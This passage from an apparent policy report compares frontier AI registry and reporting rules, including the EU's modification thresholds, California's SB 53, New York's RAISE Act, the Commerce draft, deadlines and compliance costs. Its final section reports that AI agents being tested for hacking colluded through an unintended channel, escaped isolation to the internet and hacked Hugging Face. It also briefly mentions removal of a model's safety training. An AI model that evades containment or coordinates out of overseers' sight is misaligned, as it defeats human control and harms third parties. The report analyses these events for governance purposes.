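The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) address the different problem of when a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes responsible for the result. The company becomes the modified model's provider, the EU's term for the party with legal duties, only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The "indicative criterion" is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. For the hypothetical model, that threshold is 4×10^25 operations.

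A company that doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it uses a fallback of a third of 10^25 operations (about 3.3×10^24) for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10^23 (about 3.3×10^22) for any other general-purpose model.

The Commission chose a proportion because training on a given amount of text takes more compute in a larger model, so a fixed number would be stricter on companies that modify large models. It also reasons that the original developer can't foresee how a change of this size will affect the model's risks, so the company making the change should assess them. The Commission concedes that few modifications are currently this large.

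The status of modifications below one third is less clear. The European Commission's *General FAQ* presents crossing the threshold as the specific circumstance in which a modifier becomes a provider. By contrast, Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) treats one third as a presumption and the significance of a change as a case-by-case question. The second reading fits the word "indicative" better and leaves room to cover a small modification with large effects. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point.

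The one-third test never applies to the original developer. Under the guidelines, a model begins at the start of its large pretraining run, and all later training by the developer or on its behalf belongs to the same model. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) confirms this reading. A developer could therefore double a model's training compute through reinforcement learning without creating a new model, though it would have to keep its documentation current and continue assessing the risks. The developer would revise its existing registry entry, while an outside company that exceeded the one-third threshold would open a new one.

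The outside company's documentation would cover only its modification. But if the original model has systemic risk, the company must also notify the Commission and take on the duties to assess and reduce that risk.

### "Substantially modified" in California and New York

California's *SB 53* (2025) requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The law doesn't define that phrase, but each large frontier developer must explain in its published framework how it decides that a modification is substantial. Morrison Foerster lists the same requirement for New York.

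Letting large developers set the test in their own frameworks allows them to adjust it as their methods change. The state can also enforce the test, because a large developer must comply with its own framework. But a company could write a test so vague that no change would clearly meet it, and two companies could make the same change and have different duties. Smaller frontier developers must also report substantially modified versions, but they don't have to publish a framework, so they needn't state a test.

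It is also unclear whether a change that leaves the weights alone can count. SB 53 defines an AI model as an "engineered or machine-based system" that turns inputs into outputs, which could include the filters and tools around the weights. But the law lists "other material modifications" alongside fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which suggests that the phrase covers only changes made by training. If Anthropic had released Mythos 5.2 months after Fable 5.2, this narrower reading might have let the company skip a new report, even though customers were gaining access to abilities that Fable's safeguards blocked.

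### Measure 7.6 of the EU Code

The EU Code uses a test based on the developer's own safety argument. Each Model Report must explain why the model's systemic risks are acceptable and list foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would fail. Measure 7.6 requires signatories to update the report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the explanation. It gives five examples:

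- One of the conditions the developer listed has come about.
- The model's abilities, tendencies or means of acting have changed materially, for example through post-training, new tools or more compute at run time.
- People are using the model, or building it into products, in materially different ways.
- A serious incident or near miss has occurred with the model or a similar one.
- Better test methods or other developments suggest that the risk assessment is materially inaccurate.

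This test is the only one of the four that explicitly covers changes made without training. Its weakness is that the result depends on the developer's original safety argument. Suppose one developer argues that its model is safe because it can't plan a cyberattack, and another argues that its model is safe because its safeguards would stop any attacker. If both models then become able to plan attacks, the first developer has to update its report, but the second could say that its argument still holds. A registry should therefore require an update for any large change in a dangerous ability, even if the developer still considers the risk acceptable.

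The developer also has to notice the change. To help with this, METR's example framework includes quick tests at set points, including each doubling of effective compute (compute adjusted for improvements in method), the end of each post-training phase, and the point just before the model gets new tools or new teams get access to it. A registry could require tests at similar points but require a filing only when the results differ materially from the last entry.

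An updated Model Report must include a log of what changed and why. Officials would benefit from the same log in a registry, because without it they would have to compare two long documents to find one new test score.

### The hypothetical model after 25% more training

Suppose the developer of the hypothetical model adds 3×10^25 operations of reinforcement learning, raising the total by 25%, from 1.2×10^26 to 1.5×10^26. McKernon and colleagues' rule would require a complete submission. In the EU it is still the same model, and the developer must update its Model Report if the training materially undermined its safety argument. In California, whether the developer must report the change depends on the test in its own framework.

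If another company licensed the weights and did the same training, it wouldn't meet the Commission's criterion, because 25% is less than a third. But if the developer had kept its compute secret and the company couldn't estimate it, the fallback threshold would apply, and 3×10^25 is nine times that threshold. The company's legal duties would then depend on whether it knew or could estimate the developer's compute. A registry could prevent this by giving licensees the original figure.

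Even a company that knows the reported figure can't be sure whether it has exceeded the threshold, because the Commission allows a 30% error in reported compute. If the true figure were 0.84×10^26, the threshold would be a third of that, or 2.8×10^25, and the company would have exceeded it.

A customer might also do the training through the developer's online service, without holding the weights. The Commission suggests that control of the weights may matter in deciding who made the modification, so the developer might be the responsible party.

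SB 53 is unclear about whether it covers a company that modifies another developer's model. The law counts later training, so the modified model, at 1.5×10^26 operations, qualifies as a frontier model. But a frontier developer is someone who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the law's threshold, and the outside company used only 3×10^25, so it probably has no duties under the law. If the original developer's compute also counted toward the company's total, anyone who briefly fine-tuned a downloaded frontier model would be a frontier developer.

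A registry could ask a company that makes a large modification to a model to file a short entry linked to the original model's entry. The new entry would list the original model, the compute added, the safeguards and the results of any new tests. The company shouldn't have to describe the original training, which it may know little about.

### A small fine-tune and a new tool

Next, suppose the developer fine-tunes the model on 10 billion tokens about finding and exploiting software flaws, and its success rate on a hacking test rises from 20% to 60%. By the six-operations formula, the fine-tuning takes 3×10^22 operations, or 0.025% of the original compute. That is 1/800 of the amount that would trigger the 20% compute test. An outside company doing the same work would use less than a thousandth of the compute needed to meet the one-third test.

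McKernon and colleagues' capability measure would cover this change, since the score has tripled, and so would Measure 7.6. There is good evidence that small amounts of training can have large effects. McKernon and colleagues point out that further training with relatively little compute turned GPT-3 into the conversational ChatGPT, and that a project called BadLlama easily removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2. In both examples, the model's use of abilities it largely had already changed, so they are weaker evidence that a small fine-tune could teach a model a dangerous new skill, though the result may be much the same for officials.

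Suppose the developer leaves the model's weights unchanged but gives it a tool for running commands on other computers. The model's size, compute and data stay the same, so McKernon and colleagues' rule would require a complete submission only if the developer repeated the hacking test with the new tool and the score rose enough.

Using more compute to run a model raises the same problem, because a developer can let the model make many attempts in parallel and keep any that works. Measure 7.6 mentions both tools and the compute used to run a model. SB 53 may not cover either, for the same reasons that it may not cover a change of safeguards.

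| Change to the hypothetical model | McKernon and colleagues' 20% test | EU one-third test | SB 53 | EU Measure 7.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer adds 3×10^25 operations | Complete submission | Doesn't apply | Depends on the developer's own test | Update if it undermines the safety argument |
| Another company adds 3×10^25 operations | Unclear, since the rule concerns a developer's own family | Not met, unless the fallback applies | Probably no duty for that company | Original developer updates if its argument is undermined |
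| Developer's fine-tune of 3×10^22 operations triples the hacking score | Complete submission, if the developer tests for it | Doesn't apply | Depends on the developer's own test | Update likely |
| Developer adds a tool without training | Only if a new test shows a large enough rise | Doesn't apply | Unclear | Update if the change is material |

A compute trigger is still worth keeping, because officials can check it without relying on the developer's tests. It should be used alongside a capability trigger and a short list of changes that always require an update, including new kinds of tools and weaker safeguards. That list should cover only what the developer offers, because customers will connect the model to thousands of programs and the developer can't report each one.

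### Changes outside the model

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe, sorts changes into those affecting the model, the system around it, the safeguards and the organisation responsible. The paper is about the EU's rules for high-risk systems, but a frontier registry has to deal with all four kinds of change too.

A developer can weaken the security protecting a model without releasing a new version. McKernon and colleagues say this could happen years after release, when a company may have little reason to spend money protecting an old model. The family rule would not trigger a new submission, so they rely on regular updates to record the change. A notice of any drop in security would reach officials sooner, and the developer would need to revise only the security field. Schnurr reports that the EU's guide to product rules follows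 a similar principle, since a manufacturer that substantially modifies a product doesn't have to repeat tests for the unaffected parts.

Publishing a model's weights calls for a much wider revision. Tests run with safeguards on no longer show what users can do, and the list of organisations holding a copy becomes meaningless. McKernon and colleagues' proposal would also require the published version to leave a family of closed models, since all versions in a family must have the same open-source status.

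A new use can matter even if nobody changes the software. In Schnurr's example, a company that builds a tool for ranking job applicants on top of a general chatbot becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has changed the chatbot's purpose. It is much less clear whether the company becomes one if its personnel staff merely use the chatbot to summarise applications. Schnurr explains that the EU's test for a substantial modification compares a system with an earlier assessment of its intended purpose, and general-purpose systems usually have no such assessment.

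A frontier registry should record a new use when the developer promotes it or when it affects one of the main dangers. It doesn't need to track what every customer uses the model for. If the developer begins selling the hypothetical model to power companies for controlling equipment, or starts using it to train a successor, the description of intended uses is no longer adequate.

Incidents should also lead to a review of the entry. Measure 7.6 includes near misses and incidents involving similar models, so one company's incident can give another grounds for an update. For example, after OpenAI's research model got past a web filter in September, any developer whose safety argument relied on a similar filter had reason to review it.

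SB 53 handles incidents through separate reports to the state, but its definition of a critical safety incident explicitly includes the theft of model weights only if it results in death or bodily injury. If someone stole the hypothetical model's weights, the developer might have no duty to report the theft under that provision until somebody was hurt. A registry should require an update as soon as the developer learns of a theft, because the entry's account of who holds the weights is then wrong.

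### Splitting a large change into small ones

A developer could avoid the 20% test by making several smaller changes. McKernon and colleagues compare each new version with the most capable one already in the family. If every new version becomes the next baseline, four successive increases of 19% would double the hypothetical model's compute, from 1.2×10^26 to 2.4×10^26 operations, without requiring a complete submission.

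The remedy is to compare each version with the last complete submission. The first 19% increase would still need only a name, but the second would bring the total increase to about 42% and require a full filing. The same rule should apply to test scores. Otherwise, a developer could raise a hacking score from 20% to 60% through a series of fine-tunes that each looked unimportant on its own.

The EU's one-third test has a similar weakness. The guidelines refer to the compute used for "the modification" and give no rule for a series of them. If a company could measure each modification against the latest version, three modifications of just under a third would bring the total compute to almost 2.4 times the original. Several companies could also do the work in turn, each staying below the threshold. To prevent this, a registry would have to add up all the training compute used since the last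 version with a full entry, whoever used it. Each company would need to pass its running total to the next.

A developer could also split the work by making two copies of the hypothetical model, giving each 15% more training, and averaging their weights. Each copy would stay below the 20% line, but the merged model would include 30% more training than the original. The Commission's rules for counting compute already include the training of every merged copy, and a registry could apply the same rule to updates.

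SB 53 counts compute cumulatively, so a developer can't stay below 10^26 operations by dividing a model's training into stages. Once a model is above 10^26, however, the law has no second compute threshold that triggers a new report. A developer could then avoid a new report by splitting a large change into smaller updates, if its own definition of a substantial modification applies to each update separately.

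Cumulative counting will sometimes require a filing after a series of harmless changes. If a developer added 1% of the original compute each month for routine maintenance, the total would reach 20% after 20 months. Closing the loophole is worth one extra filing in that time. The bigger limitation is that cumulative compute doesn't reflect new tools or looser safeguards, so officials would still need the version log to see how those changes accumulate.

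### Agreeing on routine changes in advance

Schnurr describes a way to avoid arguing about every update. Under the AI Act, a provider of a high-risk system that keeps learning can set out certain changes in its initial assessment, and those changes don't later count as substantial modifications as long as they stay within the limits the provider assessed.

A frontier registry could adapt this idea by using the last complete entry as the baseline. The developer of the hypothetical model might declare that it will fine-tune the model each month on customer feedback, use less than 1% of the original compute each time, and keep the hacking score below 30%. Updates within those limits would need only a new line in the version log, but an update that raised the score to 35% would need a revised entry. The cumulative compute limit would still apply.

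Developers would have an incentive to declare very broad plans for future changes. Schnurr makes a similar point about high-risk systems, whose providers can choose how widely to define the initial assessment. A registry cannot approve or reject a plan, so its rules would have to specify from the start that plans cannot cover some changes, including new pretraining runs, publishing the weights and removing safeguards.

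An update that stays within its limits can still cause problems for other companies. In one of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one AI system to score patients' risk before surgery and a second, which relies on those scores, to watch for deterioration afterwards. A planned update makes the first system more accurate but changes the distribution of its scores, so the second may perform worse even though it hasn't changed. Companies that build products on the hypothetical model could face the same problem, so a public log of version names and release dates would help them, even when an update is too small for officials to need anything more.

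## Deadlines for filing and updating

A registry can require developers to file on fixed dates, whenever something changes, or both. Fixed dates are easy to enforce because officials can see at once when a filing is missing. But a change doesn't reach the entry until the next filing date. If changes come at random times, the average wait is half the interval between reports, which is about six weeks for quarterly reports and a year for reports every two years. A version released and withdrawn between two dates may never appear.

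Event triggers make a filing due when a change happens, so the entry can be correct within days. But they depend on the developer noticing the event and admitting that it counts as a trigger. If officials hear nothing for eight months, they can't tell whether the model is stable or the developer has overlooked something.

Requiring both regular reports and updates triggered by events covers most of these gaps, because a manager must regularly confirm that there is nothing to add. It also costs more, since staff must watch for triggers all year and still prepare the regular report. American securities law combines the two by requiring listed companies to report every quarter and normally to disclose major events within four business days.

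| Scheme | First filing | Calendar report | Event that requires a filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce draft | Next quarterly date after the company plans a large run or cluster | Every quarter | None |
| McKernon and colleagues | Before public release | Twice a year | A new version well above the family's best |
| EU AI Act and Code | Notice within two weeks; Model Report by release | Every six months for the most capable models | A change that undermines the safety argument |
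| California SB 53 | Report at release | Internal-use summary about every three months | A new or substantially modified model |
| New York RAISE Act | Disclosure statement by January 1, 2027; report at release | Statement every two years; internal-use summary about every three months | As California, plus a transfer of the model or a material change to the statement |

### The Commerce draft's quarterly cycle

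The draft in the Federal Register would have required companies to file notices by April 15, July 15, October 15 and January 15. Each notice would have listed the large training runs and computing clusters that the company planned for the next six months. Because each notice covered six months and a new one was due every three, a run planned well in advance would have appeared in two notices before it began, letting officials see whether the plan had changed.

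The notice would have been a short email. The department would have replied with questions, and the company would have had 30 calendar days to answer. Each time the notice or the answers were incomplete, the company would have had 14 days to resubmit. It would have had seven days to answer any clarifying questions, though it could have asked for longer.

The draft set no deadline for the department to send its questions. If officials had taken two months to write them, the answers to questions about an April notice would have arrived in mid-July, just as the next notice was due.

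A company with no more large runs or clusters to report would still have had to email a statement of no applicable activities on each of the next seven quarterly dates. A developer whose last notice was in January 2027, for example, would have kept filing until October 2028. This is an easy way to make a company put its denial in writing, but it only works for companies that have already filed once.

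The draft's preamble describes broader reporting than the rule itself requires. According to the preamble, companies would report activities from the past quarter, planned activities, and changes to their earlier filings. The rule's text requires them to report only activities planned for the six months after the notice. On that wording, a company that decided on a 70-day training run on April 16 and trained from April 20 to June 29 would arguably have had nothing to report on July 15. Few companies could organise such a run in four days, but asking them what they had done since their last notice would have closed the gap.

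### Renewals and reports in New York and California

Section 1428, as published by the New York State Senate, requires a large frontier developer to renew its disclosure statement every two years, when ownership of the frontier model is transferred, or when there is a material change to the information in the last statement, whichever comes first. It doesn't say how many days a developer has to file after a transfer or a material change. Since a developer can't operate without a current statement, a strict reading makes the new statement due immediately. DIGIT, the state office that runs the register, could help developers by stating how long it will allow.

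The statement contains only facts about the company, so releasing a new model isn't a material change. A private developer that raises money every year may have to renew often, because each new owner of 5% changes its list of owners. A publicly traded developer, which reports only owners of 50%, could go the full two years without filing unless it moves or replaces a contact.

The duty to register can begin long before a model's release. Another section of the statute, published by the New York State Senate, defines a frontier developer to include anyone who has started training a frontier model. A company with enough revenue therefore needs a statement on file when its first qualifying training run begins.

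Information about models comes through other filings. Section 1421, also from the New York State Senate, requires the transparency report by the release of a new or substantially modified model. Large developers must also review their safety frameworks at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. California sets the same deadlines for these documents.

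A developer could use the 30 days allowed for publishing framework changes to avoid reporting an upgrade. For example, it could narrow its framework's test for a substantial modification on August 15, release the upgrade without a report on September 1, and publish the new test on September 14. The states could prevent this by making a narrower test take effect only once it is published.

Large developers must send California and New York summaries of internal-use risk every three months by default. SB 53, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, lets a developer specify another reasonable schedule in writing. The New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026), the text of section 1422, allows a different schedule only if DIGIT agrees. Because both laws require a summary of "any assessment", a developer that assessed nothing during the quarter may have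 nothing to send.

Incident reports have much shorter deadlines. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and California's SB 53 gives them 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both states require the developer to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

New York's 72-hour deadline runs from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. A registry should time its update deadlines the same way, so that a developer can't delay a filing by putting off the decision that a change is material.

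### The EU's notice and Model Report

Article 52(1) of the AI Act requires a provider to notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at most, once a model passes 10^25 FLOP or the provider learns that it will. The developer of the hypothetical model plans to use 12 times that much, so it knows before training starts that the model will pass the threshold. Even if it waited until the model did so, on the sixth day of a steady 70-day run, the notice would be due by about day 20.

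The Code of Practice, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, also requires signatories to confirm their safety frameworks within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release. Each signatory must give the AI Office an unredacted copy of its framework within five business days of confirming it. After release, the signatory must reassess the framework at least every 12 months.

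Under Measure 7.7, the Model Report is due by the time the model goes on the market. A signatory can take up to 15 business days longer if the AI Office believes the signatory is acting in good faith and the signatory promptly sends an interim report. The interim report must explain why the signatory considers the risks acceptable and how the model changes the wider risk landscape, but it needn't include the test results. The public could therefore be using a model for three weeks before officials see the evidence behind the safety argument.

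Measure 7.6 is stricter about deliberate changes than about other reasons for an update. If a developer changes a model in a way that materially undermines its safety argument, it must finish a new risk assessment and an updated report before it offers the changed version. If the reason is something else, such as an incident involving a similar model, the developer must do the same work within "a reasonable amount of time" after becoming aware of it. The developer must send either kind of update to the AI Office within five business days of confirming it. When an incident prompts the update, most of the delay could come before those five days begin.

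The Code also requires a signatory to update the Model Report at least every six months for its most capable models on the market. It can skip an update if the model's abilities, tendencies and means of acting haven't changed, if it will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model meets the Code's test for being about as safe as one already assessed. Each report must outline how the developer intends to improve the model over the next six months, which gives officials some of the advance notice that the Commerce draft was meant to provide.

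At the current pace of releases, six-month updates may seldom come due. In 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February, Mythos Preview in April, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, and the 5.2 versions in November, so the longest gap was five months. If each new model replaced its predecessor among the company's most capable models, no six-month update would have come due, and the older models would have needed updates only after specific events. However, the Code uses the plural "models", so the AI Office could insist that a recent predecessor still counts.

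### One developer's filings in 2027

A one-year timeline shows the differences. The developer of the hypothetical model starts its 70-day training run on December 21, 2026, and finishes on March 1, 2027. Internal use begins on April 1, and the public gets access on June 1. On September 1, the developer releases an upgrade made with 3×10^25 operations of reinforcement learning, and on November 1 a new investor buys 8% of the company.

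The comparison assumes a private developer that has revenue above $500 million, sells in the EU and has signed the Code. It treats the Commerce draft and the proposal by McKernon and colleagues as if they were law, and it applies the broader duty in the Commerce preamble. It also assumes that the department sends its questions on the day each notice arrives, that the state summaries go out on the last day of each quarter, and that the half-yearly check proposed by McKernon and colleagues falls six months after registration.

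Each cell gives the date the scheme would receive the information and, in brackets, how many days its record would have been out of date.

| Event | Commerce draft | McKernon and colleagues | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training ends, March 1 | April 15 (45) | June 1 (92) | June 1 (92) | June 1 (92) | June 1 (92) |
| Internal use, April 1 | May 15, if asked (44) | Not collected | June 1 (61) | June 30, if assessed (90) | June 30, if assessed (90) |
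| Release, June 1 | July 15 (44) | June 1 (0) | June 1 (0), or full report June 22 (21) | June 1 (0) | June 1 (0) |
| Upgrade, September 1 | October 15 (44) | September 1 (0) | September 7 (6), or December 1 (91) | September 1 (0), or never | September 1 (0), or never |
| New 8% owner, November 1 | Not collected | December 1, if the registry asks (30) | Not collected | Not collected | November 1 (0) |

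Some officials would have known about the model before March. If the developer had settled its plans by October 15, 2026, the Commerce Department would have received a notice that day, 67 days before training began. The European Commission would have received its notice by January 10. New York would have had the company's name by January 1, but no information about the model.

The schemes that tie a filing to release all handle the release well. Under the Commerce draft, the filing is 44 days late because deadlines follow a calendar, regardless of when customers get access. The draft handles the end of training better than the other schemes, none of which treats it as an event that requires a filing.

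The deadlines are weakest for internal use. In California and New York, the developer's staff could use the model for 90 days before the state received a summary of the risks of that use, and the public would have had the model for the last 29 of those days. The wait could be shorter if the developer assessed the risks before April and included them in its March summary. McKernon and colleagues wouldn't collect information about these risks, although their registry would receive notice of the model itself on June 1.

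When the upgrade is reported, if at all, depends on what counts as a significant change. If the upgrade is substantial by the developer's own test, both states get a report the same day. If not, they may never get one. In the EU, a developer that accepts that the upgrade undermines its safety argument must update the report before September 1 and send it within five business days. If the developer thinks its argument still holds, it doesn't have to disclose the change until the six-month deadline on December 1. That is late, but a report due on a fixed date can still limit the damage when a trigger fails.

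New York's is the only scheme certain to record the new owner, and it is certain only because the company is private. Without the event trigger, the new owner's name would not have appeared until the regular renewal on January 1, 2029, 14 months after the purchase.

The Commerce results would be much worse under the rule's own text. The upgrade uses less than 10^26 operations, so it isn't a reportable run. A developer that planned no other large run would truthfully have filed statements of no applicable activities in April, July and October, while it started using the model, released it and upgraded it. A developer that already planned a successor would have filed full notices instead, and the department could have asked about the upgrade and had an answer by November 14.

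### Whether quarterly reports are worth having

McKernon and colleagues think the Commerce Department's timetable was too demanding. They argue that quarterly reports, due whether or not anything has happened, would put constant administrative pressure on developers. They also doubt that these reports would add safety information beyond what event-triggered and less frequent scheduled updates would capture. But they reject intervals of a year or more because entries would be outdated by the end of the period. They propose that developers confirm or correct their entries twice a year.

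The complaint about pressure is fair for companies training large models. One full Commerce cycle, with 30 days for answers, 14 for a correction and 7 for clarification, takes 51 days even if officials reply instantly. The April and July notices are 91 days apart, so a company could have an answer due for more than half of that time. In a quarter with no reportable activity, though, it would only have to send one email.

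McKernon and colleagues' claim about information holds up for Anthropic's releases in 2026. If a registry had relied only on reports every January 15 and July 15, the February model would have first appeared in July, after the company had released its April and June models. Quarterly reports would have listed it in April. But if Anthropic had filed at each release, as McKernon and colleagues propose, officials would have known about every public release on the day, however often the company submitted regular reports.

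It works less well for changes that may not trigger anything under the proposal, such as new tools, longer unsupervised tasks or a bigger role in the company's own research. These changes can build up over months.

Progress has also sped up since McKernon and colleagues wrote in September 2024. METR calculates that the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models has fallen seven times as fast since February 2026 as it was falling then. At that rate, a registry would need reports every 26 days to allow no more change between them than a half-yearly check allowed in 2024. One company's loss on its own code is a narrow measure and provides little direct evidence about danger. Still, a reporting interval that seemed short enough in 2024 may be too long now.

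More frequent scheduled reports wouldn't help much in an emergency. OpenAI's pause after its research model reached the internet lasted from September 20 to October 1, 2026. A quarterly report would have arrived on October 15 and a half-yearly one the following January, both too late for officials to influence the response. Incidents like this need a reporting deadline of hours or days.

A quarterly report is best used to cover slow changes that don't trigger an update. It could be a single page on new tools, the longest unsupervised tasks, internal uses and changes to safeguards, with a statement that the rest of the entry is still correct. It could be due on the same dates as the states' internal-use summaries.

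The registry could also let a recent event filing replace the quarterly page, as long as the developer confirms the rest of the entry at the same time. In the example year, the developer would otherwise file eight times, once for each quarter and once each for internal use, the release, the upgrade and the new owner. If an event filing replaced any quarterly page due in the next 30 days, the June 1 and September 1 filings would cover the pages due on June 30 and September 30, and the developer would file six times.

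## What reporting costs and how useful the entries are

Six one-page filings a year would be little work, but a complete entry takes far more. The most specific official estimate comes from the Commerce draft. The department expected companies to spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on its survey, according to the Federal Register. If 15 companies had to file, which is the top of the department's range, each would spend about 333 hours a year. That is about 83 hours a quarter, or slightly more than a day's work for ten people.

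The department's estimate looks low for a company with a lot to report. Engineers would have to describe the training plans, security staff would have to explain how the weights are protected, and testers would have to report the red-teaming results. Lawyers would then review all of it. The department didn't break its estimate down by task, so outsiders can't tell whether it included the lawyers' time or the work of setting up records in the first year. It also described the total as covering "all new respondents", which may leave out the companies that had answered its January 2024 survey. Models trained mainly on biological data would have had a separate survey with its own hours.

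Reporting would cost little compared with training, even if the department badly underestimated the hours. At $200 an hour, its estimate of 333 hours comes to about $67,000. The hypothetical model's training run used 50,000 chips for 70 days, or 84 million chip-hours, which would cost $168 million at $2 per chip-hour. Reporting would add 0.04% to that, or 0.4% if it took ten times as many hours as estimated.

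The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act put the cost of compliance at €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. The Commission made this estimate before the Act had any rules on general-purpose models, and it can't be scaled up by price. At the same rate of about 4%, the hypothetical run would generate more than $6 million of compliance work, but the effort of describing a model doesn't grow in proportion to its training cost.

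New York will also charge developers for running its office. Section 1428, as published by the New York State Senate, has the Department of Financial Services divide the cost of administering the law among large frontier developers "in pro rata shares". It does not specify an amount or how to calculate the shares. If the office cost $5 million a year and ten developers split that equally, each would owe $500,000, more than seven times what it might spend on the Commerce survey. If the shares were proportional to revenue, a company with $50 billion in revenue would pay 100 times as much as one with $500 million.

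### Legal risk, leaks and smaller developers

Filing also carries legal risk, which staff hours don't measure. A developer's lawyers have to read every answer as possible evidence in a future lawsuit, and a listed company also has to keep its answers consistent with what it tells investors. Suppose a company wrote in its entry that it couldn't rule out its model helping somebody build a biological weapon, but left this out of its prospectus. Shareholders who lost money after an incident would want to use that entry as evidence. Because of this risk, developers will probably give vaguer answers, which would make the entries less useful to officials.

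California has tried offering a legal benefit instead. SB 813, which the governor signed in September, sets up a system to certify independent organisations to audit AI models. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) explains that if someone sues a company over harm from its AI, a completed audit is relevant to the company's liability but doesn't settle it. A registry law could treat a complete and accurate entry the same way.

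If a registry leaks, the developer suffers most of the loss, but the agency decides how much to spend on protecting it. Even the short quarterly emails that the Commerce draft required would have been valuable to competitors and spies, because they would have listed planned training runs and clusters.

A fixed reporting workload burdens small developers most. Spending 333 hours on reporting would take a negligible share of working time at a company with 5,000 staff, but nearly 1% of the working year at a laboratory of 20 people. The Commerce Department did not see this as a problem, because only large technology companies could afford a run above 10^26 operations in 2024. That will change as computing gets cheaper. If the cost per operation falls by 30% a year, the hypothetical run will cost about $28 million in five years, which a well-funded start-up could afford.

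The department expected to update its thresholds over time. SB 53 makes this routine by requiring California's Department of Technology to review the law's main definitions every year from 2027. The $500 million revenue threshold also exempts smaller developers from the heaviest duties. A registry could still cover them with a short form for the company's name, an emergency contact, the model's compute and any worrying test results.

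### Filing the same facts with several regulators

From January, the developer of the hypothetical model could owe reports under the laws of California, New York, Illinois and the EU. These laws overlap a great deal. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, compared nine state, European and voluntary frameworks and found that they share a core in which developers write and publish a safety framework, assess their models' risks and take steps to reduce them. In February, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) argued that because New York had aligned its law with California's, developers weren't yet facing the large extra burden that supporters of federal preemption had predicted. Illinois has since added mandatory audits, which neither California nor New York requires.

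Different definitions cause more trouble than different deadlines. For most incidents, a developer that reports within New York's 72 hours also meets California's longer deadline, and both states set a 24-hour limit when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the developer can't use the same compute total for the EU and California, because the EU counts the operations used for private synthetic data and SB 53 doesn't mention them. CSIS also notes that the EU's rules cover large-scale manipulation and violations of rights, while the American laws concentrate on deaths and very large financial losses, so a risk assessment written for California would be too narrow for the EU.

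A common form could serve several regulators if it collected the underlying facts and left each regulator to apply its own rules. For example, the developer would report the operations used for pretraining, reinforcement learning and data generation as three numbers, and each regulator would add up the ones its law counts. A short annex for each regulator would cover anything that only its law requires. If the shared facts take 250 hours to prepare and each annex takes 40, four separate filings would take 1,160 hours, while one common form with four annexes would take 410.

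California already has a limited version of this idea in SB 53, which lets the state designate a federal rule as a substitute for its own incident reporting. A developer can then comply with California's requirement by following the federal rule. California law has no similar provision for the other documents.

OpenAI would go much further. In June it published a blueprint that would write the California, New York and Illinois requirements into federal law and then preempt the states, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). An American developer would then have one domestic filing instead of three. But preemption would also stop states from trying anything new, and CSIS argues that their experiments have been a useful guide to what Congress could pass. Congress could instead remove most of the duplication by creating one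 federal filing that states had to accept for any fact it contained, while leaving them free to ask for more.

Reusing system cards would save time immediately. California and New York already accept them as transparency reports. But they are long and written for the public, so an official looking for the number of attempts on a hacking test may have to read a whole chapter. The developer could attach a one-page index that lists, for each registry field, the page number and the exact model version described there. The registry should keep its own copy of the card, because the company can change the one on its website. Confidential items and anything due before release would still need a separate filing.

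*New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that states use an existing platform for financial regulators to share the confidential safety reports they receive. New York is well placed to try this because DIGIT is part of the Department of Financial Services. State financial regulators already use shared systems such as the Nationwide Multistate Licensing System, where a mortgage lender keeps one record and uses it to apply for licenses in many states.

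Sharing would mainly help states that have no frontier law or no specialist staff. It wouldn't save developers any work unless California agreed to accept a New York filing in place of its own. California's reports go to its Office of Emergency Services, which isn't a financial regulator and might need special access to such a platform. Each state that joined would need confidentiality rules as strong as New York's. Otherwise, anyone could request a report from the state with the weakest rules.

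### California's first year under SB 53

SB 53's first year is almost over, but the Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to start publishing anonymised annual totals of incident reports until 2027.

The best-known incident of the year didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to the state (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). In July, OpenAI was testing how well a group of AI agents, most of them copies of an internal research model, could hack. It had switched off the safeguards that would normally block such work. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but Narayan reports that they found an unintended way to communicate, worked together to reach the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

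The law's definition of a critical safety incident explains why. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. Another clause covers models that deceive their developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if this shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. SB 1047, the stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have counted a model acting on its own in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, even if nobody was injured, so it would probably have covered the Hugging Face hack.

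The gap led to political action within weeks. In August, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards", according to *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026). On September 18, Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), which cites AI agents defeating security protocols and apparent attempts by individuals to make bioweapons with AI. *Newsom Orders California Agencies to Develop New AI Safety Plans* (Lost Coast Outpost, 2026) reports that the order asked state agencies how to widen incident reporting to cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents".

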